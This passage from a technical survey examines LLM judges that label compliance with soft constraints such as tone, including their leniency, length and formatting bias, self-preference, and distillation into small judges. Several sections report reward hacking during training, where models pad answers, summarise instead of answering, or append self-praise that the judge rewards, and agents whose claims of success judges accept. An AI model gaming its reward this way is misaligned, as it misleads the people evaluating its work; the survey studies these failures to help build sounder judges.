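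Agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Using a judge 64 times the size of the smallest one tested made no difference.

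Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The two groups also worked differently, since the experts could see each other's first scores before giving their final ones. The shop's managers might likewise agree that a letter is warm, while customers who have waited three weeks for a parcel agree that it isn't. A judge that matches the managers applies their standard, and only the shop can decide whether it wants that standard.

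So whether a letter is "warm" has a right answer when nearly everyone would agree, but probably not when people are split. A developer could ask several people about each letter and record the share who would call it warm. A letter at 60% would count as a borderline case instead of a plain yes. Asking several people costs more than asking one, and a model in reinforcement learning writes far too many letters for people to read. But a small set of these labels would show whether a judge's errors are mostly on clear cases or disputed ones.

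Clarifying a rubric may not make judges agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the rubrics of three benchmarks without seeing any human labels. Five judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase. A model that edits a rubric can define "warm" in a way that every judge follows, even if the people who wrote the instruction meant something else.

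### Newer judges

In tests of newer models from the second half of 2026, agreement with people varied widely by task. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that carry out tasks, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on about 96% of 941 rubric decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a kappa of 0.73 with legal experts and GPT-5.4 reached 0.72.

The gains are less clear for subjective criteria. He, Shan and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the ratings of software texts. None was consistently better than the judges from the original studies, two of which were versions of GPT-4. Conciseness and readability are closer to tone than task completion is, so this result is probably a better guide to soft constraints than the 96% figure.

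A slightly earlier study, *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports more encouraging results from comparing judges with three experts on 1,000 constraints. On constraints that require an understanding of meaning, kappa rose from 0.72 to 0.85 with a setup designed to keep models from favoring their own responses. Many of these constraints, such as whether a text covers a given topic, are easier to judge than tone. On length constraints, the judges' kappa was below 0.50, while scripts reached 1.00.

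Leniency varies more than the older results suggest. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges on computer-use tasks, found that judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Judges tended to accept an agent's own claim that it had succeeded. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher scores than human experts did, and GPT-5.4 was the exception.

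In the legal benchmark, the judges were too strict. For each answer they wrongly passed, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3 and the Claude and Gemini judges wrongly failed more than three. Gemini 3.1 Pro was too strict here but too lenient in the Arabic test, so leniency seems to depend on the criteria and the prompt as well as on the model. A developer therefore has to measure it on the constraints in question.

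The choice of judge can change style labels considerably. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a method for rewriting prompts in the style of different users, had four open models judge whether the same 100 rewrites had adopted the intended style. The strictest judge passed 78% and the most lenient passed 93%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was most accurate.

### How many "pass" labels are false

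A developer who filters training examples keeps only the responses that pass, so the important figure is the share of those passes that are false. It depends on three rates. Let v be the share of responses that violate the constraint, c the share of violations that the judge catches, and w the share of compliant responses that it wrongly fails. Then

false share of passes = v(1 − c) ÷ [v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 − w)]

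Suppose the shop collects 2,000 letters that should be warm, but 25% of them are cold. The judge catches half of the cold letters and wrongly fails 5% of the warm ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 warm letters | 1,425 | 75 |
| 500 cold letters | 250 | 250 |

The judge passes 1,675 letters, and 250 of them are cold. Its accuracy is 84% and its F1 on violations is 0.61, about the same as GPT-5.1's in IF-RewardBench. Yet filtering with it only reduces the share of cold letters from 25% to 15%.

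The share of false passes depends strongly on how often the model fails. If only 10% of the letters were cold, 5.5% of the same judge's passes would be false. If half were cold, 34% would be false. A failure rate that high might occur with an unusual style such as angry sarcasm. Label noise is therefore likely to be worst for the constraints the model most needs to learn.

One real test resembles the shop's example. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, 78 of which people had labeled as violations. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, caught 33 of the 78 violations and wrongly failed six of the 227 compliant responses. It passed 266 responses, of which 45 (17%) were violations. The constraints in *LIFT* concern content, tables, lists and code, so the figure for tone could differ. In the TinyJudge study,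 which tested soft constraints, between 11% and 28% of the responses that judges passed were violations.

A stricter judge isn't always better. Qwen2.5-32B caught 49 of the 78 violations but wrongly failed 96 compliant responses. It passed so few responses that the 29 violations it missed made up 18% of its passes. A developer who used it would lose far more good examples than with Gemma, and the remaining data would be no cleaner.

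Both judges were much more lenient when they read a whole document instead of just the section that the constraint applied to. With whole documents, Gemma passed 292 of the 305 pairs and caught only ten violations. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges given a long document mostly fail to find the relevant passage. Showing the judge only the relevant section is harder for tone, which usually concerns the whole text.

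False passes also add up when a response has several constraints. If each pass in the shop's example has an 85% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, a letter labeled as passing five soft constraints, about as many as VerInstruct's instructions have, has only a 44% chance of meeting all five. A letter that fails one constraint is more likely to fail others, so the share of fully compliant letters is probably higher than 44%. But a large share of the responses labeled as passing every constraint could still fail at least one.

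In reinforcement learning, the effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they are random. The shop's judge would pass 95% of warm letters and 50% of cold ones. With a reward of 1 for a pass, warm letters would average 0.45 points more than cold ones, compared with 1 point more under a perfect judge. If the judge's mistakes are random, training still moves the model toward warm letters, but more slowly. But if the judge passes cold letters because they contain the word "sorry", the model can get the full reward by adding that word to every letter.

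## Bias toward long answers and other false signs of compliance

The word "sorry" is a false sign of warmth. Length is a more general false sign of compliance, because a long response can look thorough whatever the constraint is.

A judge can mistake added length for an explanation. Suppose Dana's letter gains this sentence: "Import duty is a tax on goods from abroad, and customs will send your parcel on once it's paid." A reader new to import duty can now follow the letter. Suppose it gains this instead: "We truly appreciate your patience and understand how important this parcel is to you. Please know that your satisfaction matters greatly to us." The letter is longer, but Dana still doesn't know what import duty is, so the addition is no reason to pass it for clarity.

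A judge can pick up this habit in training, since people who compare responses often choose the longer one, and often with good reason. Checklists add another cause. Most items ask whether a response contains something, and a longer text offers more places where the judge might think it has found it. If each sentence has a 5% chance of wrongly triggering a "yes", independently of the others, the chance of a wrong "yes" for a response of n sentences is

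1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>

This is 23% for five sentences and 54% for fifteen.

### When length is the violation

Filler changes the correct label for constraints such as "be concise" or "write for a busy reader", though for many others it only wastes the reader's time. If the shop wants a note that a customer can take in at a glance, the longer letter fails because it is padded. A judge that favors length may pass it anyway or prefer it to the shorter letter, and the resulting preference pair trains the model to do the opposite of what was asked. A bias toward short answers would instead produce wrong labels for instructions such as "explain this in detail".

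### How researchers measure it

One way to test for length bias is to pad a response without changing its compliance and see whether the verdict changes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to add on-topic sentences without adding new information or changing the style. This is feasible for a factual answer but harder for tone. The filler about Dana's patience makes her letter stiffer, while a second apology might make it warmer. If the constraint is "concise", padding changes the correct label by definition. People therefore need to confirm which soft-constraint labels should stay the same after padding.

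Another method uses existing pairs of responses with known preferences. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, uses this measure:

length bias = accuracy when the longer response is better − accuracy when the shorter one is better

A judge that is right in 85% of the first group and 60% of the second has a bias of 25 points. The study also looks at informativeness, because real detail can mislead a judge. On one benchmark, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, and judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

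The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference model and reports how often the model wins. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, which they calculate with a regression. In simplified form, it is

chance of winning = σ(a + b × d)

where d is the scaled difference in length between the two responses, b is how strongly the judge's choices depend on it, and a is the model's advantage at equal length. The full version also accounts for how hard each instruction is. To get the length-controlled rate, they set d to 0. Suppose a is −0.2, b is 0.6, and the model's responses are so much longer that d is 1. The model wins σ(0.4), or 60%, of its comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.2), or 45%.

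The regression doesn't show why longer responses win. If they win partly because they explain more, setting d to 0 also removes some of the credit for explaining. The result is a useful check on a model's overall score, but it can't show whether a particular letter was padded.

### How strong the bias is in recent judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built two sets of response pairs to separate filler from content. In 50 pairs, one response expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In another 25, one response was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five judges chose the complete response in 88% to 100% of the truncated pairs, so they recognized when extra length added content, but they differed on the filler. For the filler pairs, the table shows the share in which each judge chose the longer response minus the share in which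 it chose the shorter one. The last column shows the same difference for responses formatted with markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) against plain text with the same content.

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

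Claude's preference for shorter responses is a difference of six pairs out of 50, so it may be due to chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer filler by too large a margin for chance to explain. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, and judges may react differently to padding that people write.

Stronger judges seem less biased toward long answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed, neutral piece of text to responses and found a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much larger MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a far lower length bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

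These studies use different scales, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Ordinary MT-Bench responses also vary in quality as well as length, whereas Soumik's expansions are filler by design. A judge could show almost no length bias on MT-Bench pairs and still prefer responses padded with filler, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against applying its result to other tasks or rubrics. The filler test is probably more relevant for a developer, because a model in training will produce whatever filler the judge rewards.

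### Length and item-by-item verdicts

All of these tests compare two responses, whereas a compliance label applies to only one. The closest evidence comes from exam grading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade the answers against rubrics.

Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 with every judge. However, Luna's and Sonnet's mean scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875, even though Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, which is evidence against a strong length bias. Lin attributes the correlation to judges rewarding coverage, since answers that cover more of the rubric tend to be both longer and better. Coverage could also explain any other correlation between length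 and score, including the one in AlpacaEval's regression.

This result is encouraging for constraints such as "explain import duty", but less so for tone. Most of the exam questions came with an official answer, which a constraint like warmth doesn't have. When Lin removed both the official answers and the criteria from 12 questions, the judges agreed much less and gave higher scores. They also rated all six sets of essays almost equally, whatever guidance they had. Without human graders, there is no way to know whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

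Scoring qualities separately doesn't remove the link between length and score. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length on each dimension of quality as well as overall. Some of the longer responses may have been better, so this is weak evidence of bias.

The evidence is much clearer that rewards based on separate items make models write longer responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using yes-or-no verdicts on rubric criteria as the reward. Three frontier models then compared its medical responses from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they could not.

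On seven-point scales, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 1.02 for overall quality. Its responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. This run used the better of two training judges, GPT-OSS-120B. That judge agreed with the frontier models on about 92% of criteria, so mistaken verdicts are unlikely to be the main cause.

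Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are the cause. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out had 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could ramble. Their evidence is a correlation, as they acknowledge, but this weighting clearly favors longer answers. If a letter about a parcel can earn points for coverage on five items and lose points for long-windedness on only one, the model will learn to write long letters even when the judge is perfectly accurate.

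### Checklist feedback on AlpacaEval

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports both kinds of AlpacaEval win rate, so readers can estimate how much of each gain is associated with length. All the methods in the table train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs but differ in how they choose the better response. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models. UltraFeedback's method averages a judge's ratings of four general qualities. The last row uses the checklist method's judge without a checklist. Brackets show changes from the starting model.

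| Source of preferences | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 36.2 (+2.7) | 37.1 (+0.9) |
| Skywork | 44.8 (+11.3) | 41.5 (+5.3) |
| ArmoRM | 37.6 (+4.1) | 38.1 (+1.9) |
| UltraFeedback | 33.7 (+0.2) | 38.7 (+2.5) |
| Judge without checklist | 28.8 (−4.7) | 33.4 (−2.8) |

Length control removes 1.8 of the 2.7 points that checklists gained and 6.0 of the 11.3 that Skywork gained. Checklists therefore lose a larger share of their gain, about two-thirds compared with about half. The checklists' remaining 0.9 points could easily be due to chance, since AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions. So these figures give little reason to think that checklists prevent a model from learning to write longer responses, although checklists do much better than the same judge without them.

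Results from a second judge-based benchmark, Arena-Hard, complicate this. Arena-Hard has a style-controlled score that adjusts for length and formatting. With that adjustment, the checklist gain rises from 3.3 points to 5.6, and Skywork's rises from 3.8 to 7.5. The checklist-trained model therefore learned more than how to exploit a preference for long, well-formatted text.

Neither benchmark mainly measures compliance with constraints, and overall judgments reward much that the instruction didn't ask for. Skywork's model does better than the checklist model on both benchmarks, even after the adjustments. But training with Skywork lowered by 1.9 points the share of FollowBench instructions for which every constraint was met, while training with checklists raised it.

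### Polish and relevance mistaken for compliance

In the markdown test, four of the five judges strongly favored formatted text even though the content was identical. This could reflect a real advantage if formatting makes text easier to read. Soumik checked this with two people on 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges, which is a large gap, though from a small sample. A judge with this preference might count bold headings in the parcel letter as a sign of clarity, although most people wouldn't put headings in an informal note to a customer.

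LLMBar, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether judges prefer a polished response to one that follows the instruction. Each of its 419 pairs has one response that follows the instruction and one that doesn't, and in many pairs the noncompliant response is more appealing on the surface. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B picked the right response in 46.3% of the pairs, no better than guessing, while Qwen3-32B did so in 67.8% and GLM-5.1, the best judge, in 90.0%. On 200 of the pairs, Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 74.0% to 87.0% when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The same prompt also reduced its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. The other judges improved less on LLMBar or not at all.

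A judge can also wrongly pass a response because it is about the right subject. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 verdicts in which the training judge had marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all disagreed. In 21.1% of these cases, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. In another 17.9%, the judge had inferred a claim that the response never made. Either error could give Dana's original letter a false pass. The weaker of the two training judges made about seven times as many such errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same mix.

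### Preference for a judge's own kind of text

Judges may also favor responses that they or related models wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. Twelve models judged their own responses and one another's. The measure counts only criteria that a response failed:

self-preference = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

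A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, where programs determine the correct verdicts, eleven of the twelve judges scored above 1, but the result was statistically clear for only two, Qwen3 235B at 1.30 and Gemma 3 27B at 1.08. GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but it failed so few criteria that the true ratio could be between 0.48 and 2.53.

The criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, are closer to soft constraints because many of them are subjective. The correct verdicts are also less certain here, since they come from a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 scored 1.54 and gave itself about four points more, on a 100-point scale, than its general leniency would predict. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.71, so it was stricter with itself than with others. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, which suggests that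 it may affect labels for tone more than labels for facts.

Self-preference was much weaker when judges assessed criteria separately than when they compared two responses. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it further but didn't remove it. In the exam study, the judges showed no sign of it, and their mean scores for the two models differed by no more than 0.012. *Play Favorites* found that judges' self-preference barely changed after an adjustment for length, so length bias alone doesn't explain it.

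Whether self-preference affects training depends on where the responses come from. In Guo and colleagues' RECAST dataset, the models that wrote the responses also ranked them, so self-preference could have affected the rankings. The checklist project's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is a larger model from the same family as the one it helped to train. Because it compared two responses from the same model, any bonus for familiar text should mostly cancel out. The bonus would not cancel out in a filter that keeps every response above a fixed score.

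### The universal requirement

When Viswanathan and colleagues first trained models on checklist scores, some responses gave an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. For the parcel request, a model might write, "This letter apologizes warmly, explains import duty in simple terms and offers to refund the postage." A judge looking for warmth, an explanation and a refund could find a sign of each, even though the model hasn't written the letter.

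Their remedy was to add one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this universal requirement, the response must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information, and its degree of formality or friendliness must suit the context. The item is the checklist's main protection against padding, but it combines two questions, which breaks their own rule that each item should cover a single aspect of quality.

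This protection weakens as the checklist gets longer. Suppose the overview averages 90 on the ordinary items and gets 20 on the universal requirement, while a real letter gets 75 and 85. With the three items from the parcel checklist, whose weights add up to 250, the letter wins with a weighted mean of 78 to the overview's 70. With ten ordinary items of weight 80, the universal requirement is only a ninth of the total weight, and the overview wins by 82 to 76. A developer could avoid this by counting the other items only if a response passes the universal requirement.

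Since every checklist has this item, the main training results don't isolate its effect.

### AdvancedIF's measures against gaming

In early training runs for AdvancedIF, models praised their own work with lines such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge rewarded it. He et al. then added two criteria to every training rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off. Their reward is all-or-nothing, so a response that fails either criterion earns no reward however long the rubric is, whereas the universal requirement counts for less in a long rubric.

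One example from He and colleagues is a request for a few number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the trained model followed most of the jokes with a note explaining which requirements they met, then repeatedly revised one joke and reprinted the whole set. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. The researchers conclude that the criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples like this one and don't count how often the behavior occurred. The criteria also target gaming that the researchers had already seen. A letter padded with polite filler could pass both criteria, because it contains no self-evaluation and ends with a full sentence.

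They also fine-tuned the training judge on human verdicts, which they say makes it harder to fool, and used a different model, o3-mini, to grade the final benchmark. A separate grader makes it less likely that the measured gains come from exploiting quirks of the training judge, but it protects less against a bias that both judges share.

### Comparing responses from one model and matching lengths

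Viswanathan and colleagues sampled both responses in each preference pair from the model they were training. Two responses from one model tend to be formatted and phrased in similar ways, so the judge is less likely to reward one model's style over another's. But the responses can still differ in length, and the method doesn't help with labeling a single response.

A developer could then match lengths, for instance by keeping only pairs of letters with similar word counts. This removes length as a reason for the judge's choice, but it would also discard the best training examples for "be concise", which contrast a short letter with a padded one. The developer would have to exempt every constraint about length, including implied ones such as "for a busy reader".

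Matching lengths may not be enough, even where it makes sense. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models whose answers became less appropriate when the reward was a sum of rubric criteria. A version whose responses were 42% shorter was no more appropriate, and the paper concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". Changing the weights of the criteria didn't solve the problem either, which suggests that giving more weight to what a response should leave out won't by itself fix a rubric that rewards additions.

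Changing how the criteria were combined did help. The paper's method groups and merges related criteria before judging them. When both methods had the same maximum answer length, judges who didn't know which method produced each answer preferred its answers to those from the summed reward in 83% of the decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. In dialogue, which is closest to writing with a required tone, a simpler method that had the judge weigh all the criteria together did nearly as well. This conflicts with the advice to ask about one constraint at a time, although asking that way makes individual labels more accurate. A developer may therefore want to judge constraints separately when labeling data, but in groups or all together when computing the reward.

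*Rubric Dropout* (2026) still sums the scores for individual criteria but leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, scoring all responses to a prompt on the same remaining ones. This is meant to stop a model from relying on a fixed template that satisfies a known list, and it should reduce the reward for writing one sentence for each expected item. It is less likely to discourage filler that makes a response look better on every item, because such filler gets the same undeserved credit whichever criteria remain.

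## Training small models to do the judging

In VerIF, waiting for QwQ-32B's verdicts took about 80% of the time in each training step. To shorten such waits, several teams have trained smaller models to do the judging.

A judge's speed depends on more than its size. Zeng and colleagues timed 100 steps of reinforcement learning with different judges. The run took 6.9 hours with programs alone and 11.8 hours with Qwen2.5-32B as judge. It took 20.4 hours with Qwen3-8B, a quarter of that size, probably because this model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small judge that answers yes or no immediately should save the most time.

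### How a small judge learns from a large one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. To distill a judge for the parcel letters, a developer would

1. collect instructions and have several models of varying ability write responses, so that the student sees many kinds of bad letters as well as good ones;
2. have the teacher label each response, for example with a "no" for clarity on Dana's letter;
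3. remove labels that look unreliable;
4. fine-tune the student on the rest.

For one label, the loss in the last step is

loss = −log P(teacher's verdict | instruction, response)

where P is the probability that the student gives to that verdict. If the student gives the teacher's "no" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.6. At 90%, it is 0.1. The formula takes no account of whether the teacher is right. If the teacher passes letters that mention import duty without explaining it, the student learns to pass them too.

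### Copying a teacher's verdicts

Peng and colleagues distilled a judge called IF-Verifier-7B from QwQ-32B, using the 130,000 judged responses they had collected. They trained it to write both QwQ's step-by-step reasoning and its verdicts, and they describe no step for removing wrong verdicts. IF-Verifier-7B takes about 120 seconds per batch on one GPU, while QwQ takes 180 seconds on eight. That is a twelfth of the GPU time, but it shortens each training step by only about a quarter unless the developer adds GPUs.

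They then trained the same model, Tülu 3 SFT, with three different judges for the soft constraints. One was the 7B model they had used to build IF-Verifier.

| Judge in training | IFEval | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| 7B model before distillation | 77.1 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

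The largest gap between student and teacher, 4.5 points, is on IFEval. But IFEval has only hard constraints, and programs checked those in all three runs, so this gap is weak evidence about verdicts on tone. On the two benchmarks with soft constraints, the student did about as well as the teacher. It isn't clear how much of this came from distillation, which raised the score by 6.8 points on FollowBench but didn't help on CFBench.

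Peng and colleagues don't compare IF-Verifier's verdicts with people's. IF-Verifier was trained to copy QwQ, which was poor at finding violations in IF-RewardBench. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes a similar judge based on Qwen3-8B, with an even weaker teacher, Qwen3-32B. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues measured an F1 on violations of 0.336 for Qwen3-32B and 0.282 for Qwen3-8B, so even if the smaller model copied its teacher perfectly, it would get only slightly better at finding violations.

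### Filtering the verdicts first

A student model can become more accurate than its teacher if the developer removes enough of the teacher's mistakes. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) put most of their effort into this step in *IF-CRITIC*. They collected 110,000 responses from 15 models and trained a checklist generator to list each instruction's constraints. They inspected 1,000 of its checklists by hand and found that 97.5% were entirely correct. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, then wrote five critiques of each response. Each critique gave a short explanation and a yes-or-no verdict for every constraint.

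The filter has four stages. First, two other models check each explanation and whether the verdict follows from it, which removed 11.3% of the data. Second, for length constraints, a program counts the words in the relevant passage, and DeepSeek-R1 revises its critique to match the count. Third, a majority vote settles each verdict, and the filter drops the constraint if fewer than 75% of the critiques agree. Finally, the filter keeps the explanation that most resembles the others supporting the majority verdict.

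Voting can remove many errors. If the teacher is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, keeping only the labels on which at least four of five verdicts agree would make 99.7% of them correct. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In a manual check of 353 filtered verdicts, 96% were correct. For tone, voting also leaves the student with few borderline cases, because the teacher is most likely to disagree with itself about letters that are only fairly warm.

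The student, a 14-billion-parameter model, learned first from the filtered critiques by supervised fine-tuning and then from preference pairs. Suppose it judges Dana's letter correctly on warmth and style but wrongly passes it on clarity. That critique becomes the worse one in a pair. The better one is the same except for the part about clarity, which comes from another attempt in which the student reached the right verdict, so training concentrates on the clarity error. This method raised average F1 from 0.819 to 0.865, whereas pairs of complete critiques lowered it to 0.805.

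The table shows F1 on violations when each judge assesses all the constraints in one call. People labeled the first three test sets, and programs labeled the fourth.

| Judge | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic (14B) | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.655 | 0.892 |
| o4-mini | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.828 |
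| QwQ-32B | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.570 | 0.793 |

IF-Critic beat its teacher on all four sets and Gemini-3-Pro on two. Much of this performance came from the filter, since a student trained on unfiltered critiques averaged only 0.790 on the F1 measure used for the preference experiments. However, the most valuable stage counts words, which doesn't help with judging tone. Wen and colleagues don't report separate scores for style, so IF-Critic's advantage there could be smaller.

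IF-Critic was also the better judge for training. With IF-Critic as the judge in GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from meeting every constraint on 46% of CFBench instructions to 59%. With QwQ-32B as the judge, it reached 54%, and each training step took about three times as long. Collecting the critiques cost about $4,000 in fees for the teacher and other models.

### Learning from human verdicts

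AdvancedIF (He et al.) uses labels from people instead of a teacher model. Annotators judged whether each response met each criterion in its rubric and explained why. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which it agreed with the annotator. Maverick isn't small, since it uses 17 billion parameters for each token and stores many more, but the same method could work for a smaller model.

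He and colleagues tested it on held-out human verdicts. In the table, the first score counts a prompt as correct only if the judge gets every criterion right. The second is F1 on unmet criteria.

| Judge | Whole rubric | Unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick before training | 0.515 | 0.506 |
| After imitation | 0.656 | 0.535 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 | 0.591 |
| o3-mini | 0.706 | 0.633 |
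| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.740 | 0.685 |

The trained verifier was slightly better than o3-mini at judging whole rubrics but worse at spotting individual unmet criteria. Its errors are probably concentrated in fewer prompts, which suits an all-or-nothing reward because one wrong verdict can be as harmful as three. A developer who wants a label for each constraint would do better with o3-mini.

One example suggests that training the verifier also made it harder to fool. The prompt asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. A model trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote the invitation, then repeatedly recounted its exclamation points and rewrote the text. A model trained with the new verifier wrote the invitation and stopped, but it used ten exclamation points, an error that a program would have caught.

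### One small judge or three specialists

Zeng and colleagues' TinyJudge uses separate judges for three types of soft constraint. The style judge covers tone and persona, the semantic judge covers required or forbidden content and devices such as metaphor, and the structure judge covers how a text is organized, such as whether the ending refers back to the opening. Gemini 3 Pro added a soft constraint to each request, then labeled responses from three models as compliant or not. The judges trained on these labels have only 0.6 billion parameters each.

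They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these specialists and, for comparison, with Qwen3-32B as the judge of the same types of constraint.

| Benchmark | Before training | Qwen3-32B as judge | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Multi-IF | 51.1 | 57.1 | 64.9 |
| IFBench | 28.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| CFBench | 44.0 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| FollowBench | 61.4 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Average | 51.6 | 57.3 | 61.5 |

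The specialists gave better results on every benchmark, and 100 training steps took 8.1 hours instead of 23.4. But the first three benchmarks contain only hard constraints, so most of the average doesn't measure tone or style. Scores there may have improved because more consistent soft verdicts interfere less with what the model learns from the programs. On FollowBench, which includes soft constraints, the specialists lead by only 1.1 points.

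Their lead on CFBench is larger, at five points, but that score may be inflated because Zeng and colleagues had also used CFBench to choose the three types. They had trained a model on each of seven types and kept the three whose models scored best. On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, the 7B model's score didn't improve (5.995 before training and 5.972 after).

To find out whether specialization helps, they also trained single judges to cover several types. These scores are averages of IFEval and CFBench:

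| Size of each judge | Three specialists | One judge, same three types | One judge, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4 | | |
| 1.7B | 67.4 | 65.5 | 62.4 |
| 4B | 68.8 | 66.8 | 63.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two columns of scores, where specialists lead by about two points. Three 0.6B judges also beat one 1.7B judge of about the same combined size. The last column is about five points below the first, but the model in those runs also trained on four more types of constraint, so the larger gap may come from the training data as well as the judge.

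### How small a judge can be

TinyJudge worked about as well with judges of 0.6B parameters as with 4B ones, whereas Wen and colleagues found that models of around 8B were too small for IF-Critic. The tasks differ, since IF-Critic has to explain its verdict on every constraint in one pass, while a TinyJudge specialist only answers yes or no about one type of constraint.

Small models may also be better at recognizing compliance than at stating a verdict. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to science questions as the reference. Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.443 against GPT-4o's. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the unchanged model's internal activations after it had read the answer and the criterion. The probe reached 0.835.

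Training with this probe as the judge also produced a better model than training with Qwen3-8B's written verdicts (0.643 against 0.594 on GPT-4o's rubric scores), and judging took less than a tenth of the time. Probes on larger models were more accurate but produced worse models. The 8B probe had a macro-F1 of 0.864, but the model trained with it scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme score, which leaves GRPO little training signal. Developers should therefore test a small judge in training, as well as measure its accuracy, before choosing it.

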